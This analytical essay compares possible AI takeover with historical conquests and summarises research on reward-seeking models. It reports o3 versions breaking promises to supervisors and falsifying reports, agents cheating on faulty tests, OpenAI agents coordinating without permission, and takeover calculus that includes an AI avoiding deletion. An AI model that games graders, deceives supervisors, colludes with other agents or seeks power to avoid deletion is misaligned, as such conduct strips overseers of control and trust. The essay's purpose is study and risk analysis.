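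He argues that neither trade nor competition between superintelligent AIs would be likely to save humans. Gains from trade can disappear when technology changes, he says, even after thousands of years. Competition didn't help horses either, because it gave American farmers more reason to switch to tractors. A farmer who kept horses out of affection had higher costs than a neighbour with a tractor. Competition would protect the weaker party only if some of the competitors needed or cared about that party.

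Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of technology, pointed out in 2015 that people, unlike horses, own property and can vote. When horses' work lost its value, they had no other income. People could live off their land, houses and shares even if nobody hired them. They can also vote for taxes on machines, payments to those without work or limits on automation.

This is a good reason not to expect the human population to follow the same curve, at least while people control their governments. Property alone would be weaker protection. The Cherokees owned farms, mills and livestock, but they couldn't vote in American elections. In 1830 the House of Representatives voted 102 to 97 for the law that authorised their removal.

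## What changes when the stronger party is an AI system

Unlike the settlers who took the Cherokees' land, an AI system would not have ordinary human needs, and it could copy itself. It would also have been trained by the people it might displace, who could switch it off, and it could not live off the land as the settlers did. Some of these differences make the historical cases more alarming as precedents, and others make them less so.

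### Goals

The Spaniards wanted silver and noble titles, and both gave them reasons to keep people alive. They needed people to mine the silver, and a title means little without people to look up to its holder. An AI that wanted energy or computing power would have no such reason once it could get them without human help, so extinction is a greater danger than it was in Mexico.

Drexler, a researcher who studies advanced technologies, counters that AI systems did not evolve through a struggle to survive and reproduce, as humans and other animals did. So we shouldn't assume that a capable one will fear death or crave territory. Conflict could still arise without those drives, since Miller's cancer-curing AI would seek computing power simply because it was useful.

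Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if AIs held full power and kept expanding their industry, the expansion would kill everyone unless the AIs had some motive to keep humans alive. The motive might not have to be strong. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online post, guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth or less. Earth receives about half a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could build in space would lose very little by leaving the planet to us. It would lose more from delay, because it would have to expand more slowly to avoid wrecking the human habitat. The reader thought this delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that the chance of a takeover killing billions of people was closer to 50% than 99%.

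White Georgians could not get cotton land as cheaply elsewhere, but an AI able to expand into space could get resources without taking them from people. This difference is somewhat hopeful, because such an AI might spare people even if it cared about them only slightly. Until an AI could expand into space, though, the nearest resources would be the farmland, rivers and power stations that people use, and an AI racing against a rival might be unwilling to wait even a month for resources from space.

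An AI might learn to care about people from human writing. Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers first train AI systems on human writing, so the systems have concepts such as honesty and harm before later training shapes their aims. Our ancestors couldn't evolve a desire to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. An AI that understands honesty won't necessarily be honest, but it is probably easier to train an AI to value something it already understands.

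Carlsmith wrote this in November 2025, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He thought AI systems had so far misbehaved mostly for recognisable reasons, such as trying to finish a task. He criticised people who treated every bad incident as evidence that AI would be hard to control but didn't count ordinary good behaviour as evidence that it would be easy. Still, he suspected that the systems' motives were stranger than they looked.

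Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would turn the world into something worthless to us. Carlsmith replies that an AI doesn't need to share our hopes for the future if it reliably refuses to deceive people or seize power. He compares it to image-recognition software, which doesn't see cats exactly as humans do but identifies them well enough to be useful. The comparison is limited because misidentifying a cat rarely does lasting damage. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated AIs to turn down power, and hopes to do so only briefly, if at all.

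Human-like goals would not be enough to protect people either, since the men who worked the Taíno to death had human motives. If AI systems turn out to think much as we do, history will be a better guide to their behavior, but not necessarily a more comforting one.

### Origin

Developers have more control over an AI system than any conquered people had over its invaders. They choose what it learns from, test it in invented situations, examine its internal workings and can switch it off if they don't like what they find. The Aztecs couldn't shape Cortés's upbringing or test beforehand whether he would take their ruler hostage. The sultan who trained the Mamluks came closest to having this kind of control, but he couldn't retrain them quickly or inspect their loyalties.

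This is the best reason to doubt that AI will repeat the conquests. Its strength depends on whether training produces the aims developers intend.

In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, an automated grader scores an AI's work, and the AI becomes more likely to do whatever earned high scores. The AI might learn to pursue what its developers want, or it might learn to pursue high scores. As long as the grader gives high scores for what the developers want, nobody can tell which by watching the AI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The paper comes from researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

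Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four points in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy might learn that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred single ones, while another learned the reverse. If both copies followed the grader's supposed preference, they were putting the grader ahead of the users. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, versions from later in the training run favored the grader more strongly. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

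Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. They told some copies of the AI that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and told others the opposite. The AI then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to complete its work. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
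|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The AI's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. A second test, in which the AI could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

The method seems fairly reliable. Højmark and colleagues first tested it on three models, each trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please, though it did less well with the model trained to please users. The trend towards the grader was weaker on some sets of coding tasks than on others. These versions of o3 lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release, so the figures don't show how often a released model would break a promise.

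An AI that wants high scores has a very different goal from a conqueror who wants to rule an empire. It could still be dangerous, because its only reason to be honest might be that it thinks someone is grading honesty. Punishing it for lying might just teach it when graders check. It could then behave well under supervision and badly elsewhere, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, even if it had never planned to betray anyone.

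In the experiment, the developers gave copies of the same system opposite beliefs and compared what each copy did, which Moctezuma could not have done with Cortés. So the difference in origin weakens the historical argument, provided that developers look for unintended aims and act on what they find. It weakens the argument much less once an AI is running on computers that its developers don't control.

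### Dependence

A band of Spaniards cut off from home could still grow food and start families with local people. AI systems can't yet sustain themselves, because they depend on people to make their chips, run the power stations that supply their electricity and repair the buildings that house them. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to run the grid.

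In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will depend on people. Cotra now works at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Lee is a journalist who writes about AI. Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if its population could keep growing after every human had died. It would need to mine quartz, turn it into chips, run power stations and repair its own robots. She guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of this within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

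They disagree mainly about robots. Factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but these robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mostly because their brains aren't good enough, and AI companies are improving those quickly. If she is right, the number of useful robots could grow fast. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would pass 10 million a year within a decade.

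Lee thinks robots' bodies are a bigger obstacle. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when it gets cut, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor may not be worth making. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote about small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

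Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If every worker in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of what those workers know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing, has never been written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories are already struggling to meet demand. She also expects AI to become better at working things out by trial and error.

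Automation could leave people vulnerable well before AI stops needing human workers altogether. Threatening or bribing tens of millions of people around the world would be very hard. But Cotra notes that if AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand workers, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could keep it running. Lee thinks AI will need many more people than that for a long time, because someone will have to be at a mine in Chile, for example, to do the 1% of the work that a robot can't.

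But AI could rule people while it still needed them. Lee thinks that at least a decade before becoming fully self-sufficient, an AI could in principle run a society by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces, though he hopes nobody would put up with this. The Spaniards governed Mexico while relying on its people for food and labour. Dependence is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI would kill everyone soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take control. Being needed also stops protecting people once a substitute arrives, as happened with the Taíno.

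### Copying and speed

Cortés couldn't be in two places at once. If a second Cortés had commanded the garrison at Tenochtitlan, he might have prevented the massacre that turned the city against the Spaniards. Cortés's skills were also lost when he died in 1547.

Developers can copy an AI along with everything it has learned. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic predicts that by about 2027 the computers used to train a leading model will be able to run millions of copies of it, and that each copy could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. According to Fortune (2026), he asks readers to imagine a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

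Cold Takes argues that even AI copies of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they acted together. The conquistadors' main handicap was their small number, and these AIs would not share it. That would make them more dangerous than Cortés was, but it would also make his methods less relevant, since a force of millions would have less need for local allies like the Tlaxcalans.

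Speed would help AIs most in work that involves no waiting. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person does almost two years of thinking in a week. But as Amodei acknowledges, the physical world may slow it down. Suppose half the time on a project goes on pouring concrete, waiting for test results and persuading officials. If AI does the other half 100 times faster, the project finishes only about twice as fast. An AI could therefore gain a large advantage in hacking or propaganda long before it could build the mines and factories it would need to survive without people.

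Copies of the same AI are likely to share its weaknesses, which is a drawback for an attacker. Ireland's poor depended largely on a single variety of potato, which farmers grew as clones, and in the 1840s one disease ruined it across the country. Similarly, a safeguard that works against one copy of an AI should work against most of the others, and developers can learn about all of them by studying one. Overall, though, copying and speed strengthen the argument from history. A modest advantage in skill matters much more when an AI can act in many places at once, and switching off one copy leaves the others running.

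### Unity

Large numbers of AIs would be a much greater threat if they acted together. Carlsmith says they might do so because they share long-term goals, or because they make a deal that serves their separate goals, as Cortés and the Tlaxcalans did. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals, but each copy might want power only for itself, like clones of a selfish psychopath. AIs from different companies are trained differently, though the methods may be similar enough to produce the same faults.

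The risk of a takeover depends heavily on whether these faults occur together. Suppose a takeover would require AIs from five companies, and each has a 50% chance of being willing to take part. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five are willing is only about 3%. If the same fault affects either all of them or none, it is 50%.

AIs can also influence each other after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

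Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether it had been accepted. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them cheated.

To see how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see six neighbours' work. In each network, Vaid also planted 64 honest agents that either stayed silent or posted warnings about the faulty test. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the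 others 2%.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in a separate incident, OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated with each other on a large scale without permission.

Neither finding shows that AIs have a common aim against humans. The agents METR studied were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer so that they would pass a test. Vaid's agents each had a problem they couldn't solve honestly and saw a way around the rule in a teammate's work, so they didn't need to agree on anything.

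Other results from Vaid's experiments are evidence against the agents sharing a goal. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so cheating may spread more or less easily in other kinds of work.

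Both findings still weaken the hope that AIs will reliably keep each other in check. An AI that is supposed to report another AI's misconduct might copy it instead. AIs could also turn against people separately. Carlsmith imagines a case in which one company's AI goes rogue, people ask another company's AI to help stop it, and the second AI goes rogue too. Something similar happened to Moctezuma. According to Spanish accounts, he exchanged friendly messages with the commander sent to arrest Cortés, but most of that commander's soldiers ended up fighting for Cortés. Disunity among AIs therefore helps people only if some of the AIs remain on the human side.

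### When seeking power is worth the risk

Whatever an AI's goals are, it may have to weigh the benefits of taking over against the chance of failing. In 2021 Carlsmith argued that highly capable AIs with the wrong objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans. He later decided that he had left this idea too vague, because an AI can have some reason to seek power without having enough reason to try. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, published in 2024, he divides the decision into five factors:

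- Satisfaction is how much the AI values the best it can do without a takeover.
- Ambition is how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful takeover.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying or killing.
- The fourth factor is its estimate of the chance of success.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the idea of trying and failing.

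Carlsmith's later example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to give up her normal life and go into hiding. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, whether she likes her job, whether she thinks stealing is wrong and whether she fears getting caught.

Some invented numbers show how the factors combine. Suppose an AI values carrying on as normal at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, but its dislike of lying lowers the value of success to 80. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 80 × *p*, so the AI should try only if *p* is above 75%. If it valued carrying on as normal at 79, it would need a chance of almost 99%. With the original 60, if its dislike of lying lowered the value of success to 50, it would never try, because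 even certain success would be worth less than carrying on.

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would face little risk of failure and could probably find a method that didn't involve anything it disliked. In the example, *p* would be close to 100% and the AI would not need to lie, so it would take over even if it valued carrying on as normal at 95. Bostrom once imagined an AI that had to make at least one paperclip and took over the world to keep checking that it had. This makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

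Cortés nearly died attempting his takeover, but he had sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba and would probably have gone to prison if he had returned. A contented landowner would have had less reason to take that risk. An AI that expects its developers to delete it is in a position more like Cortés's, so treating AIs better might make them less willing to take such risks.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers should give an AI what it wants if this is safe and takes few resources. An AI that wanted high scores, as late versions of o3 seem to have done, would be easy to please, unlike the conquistadors. Atahualpa had his people fill a room with gold for Pizarro, who took it and had him killed. Developers could make Atahualpa's mistake if an AI wanted high scores only to avoid retraining until it was strong enough to pursue something else.

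Carlsmith compares preventing an AI takeover to preventing crime, which societies do partly by making it hard to get away with and partly by teaching children that it's wrong. He thinks other AIs could help keep any single system from being able to take over easily. But people would then depend on those AIs, which might join the takeover or rebel separately. If development continues as it is, he expects there will eventually come a point when humans keep their power only if restrictions on AIs work or the AIs choose not to seize it.

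An AI's choice about whether to try to take over could change even if its goals didn't. With the numbers in the original example, the AI would leave people in charge if a takeover had a 70% chance of success, but would attempt one if the chance were 80%.
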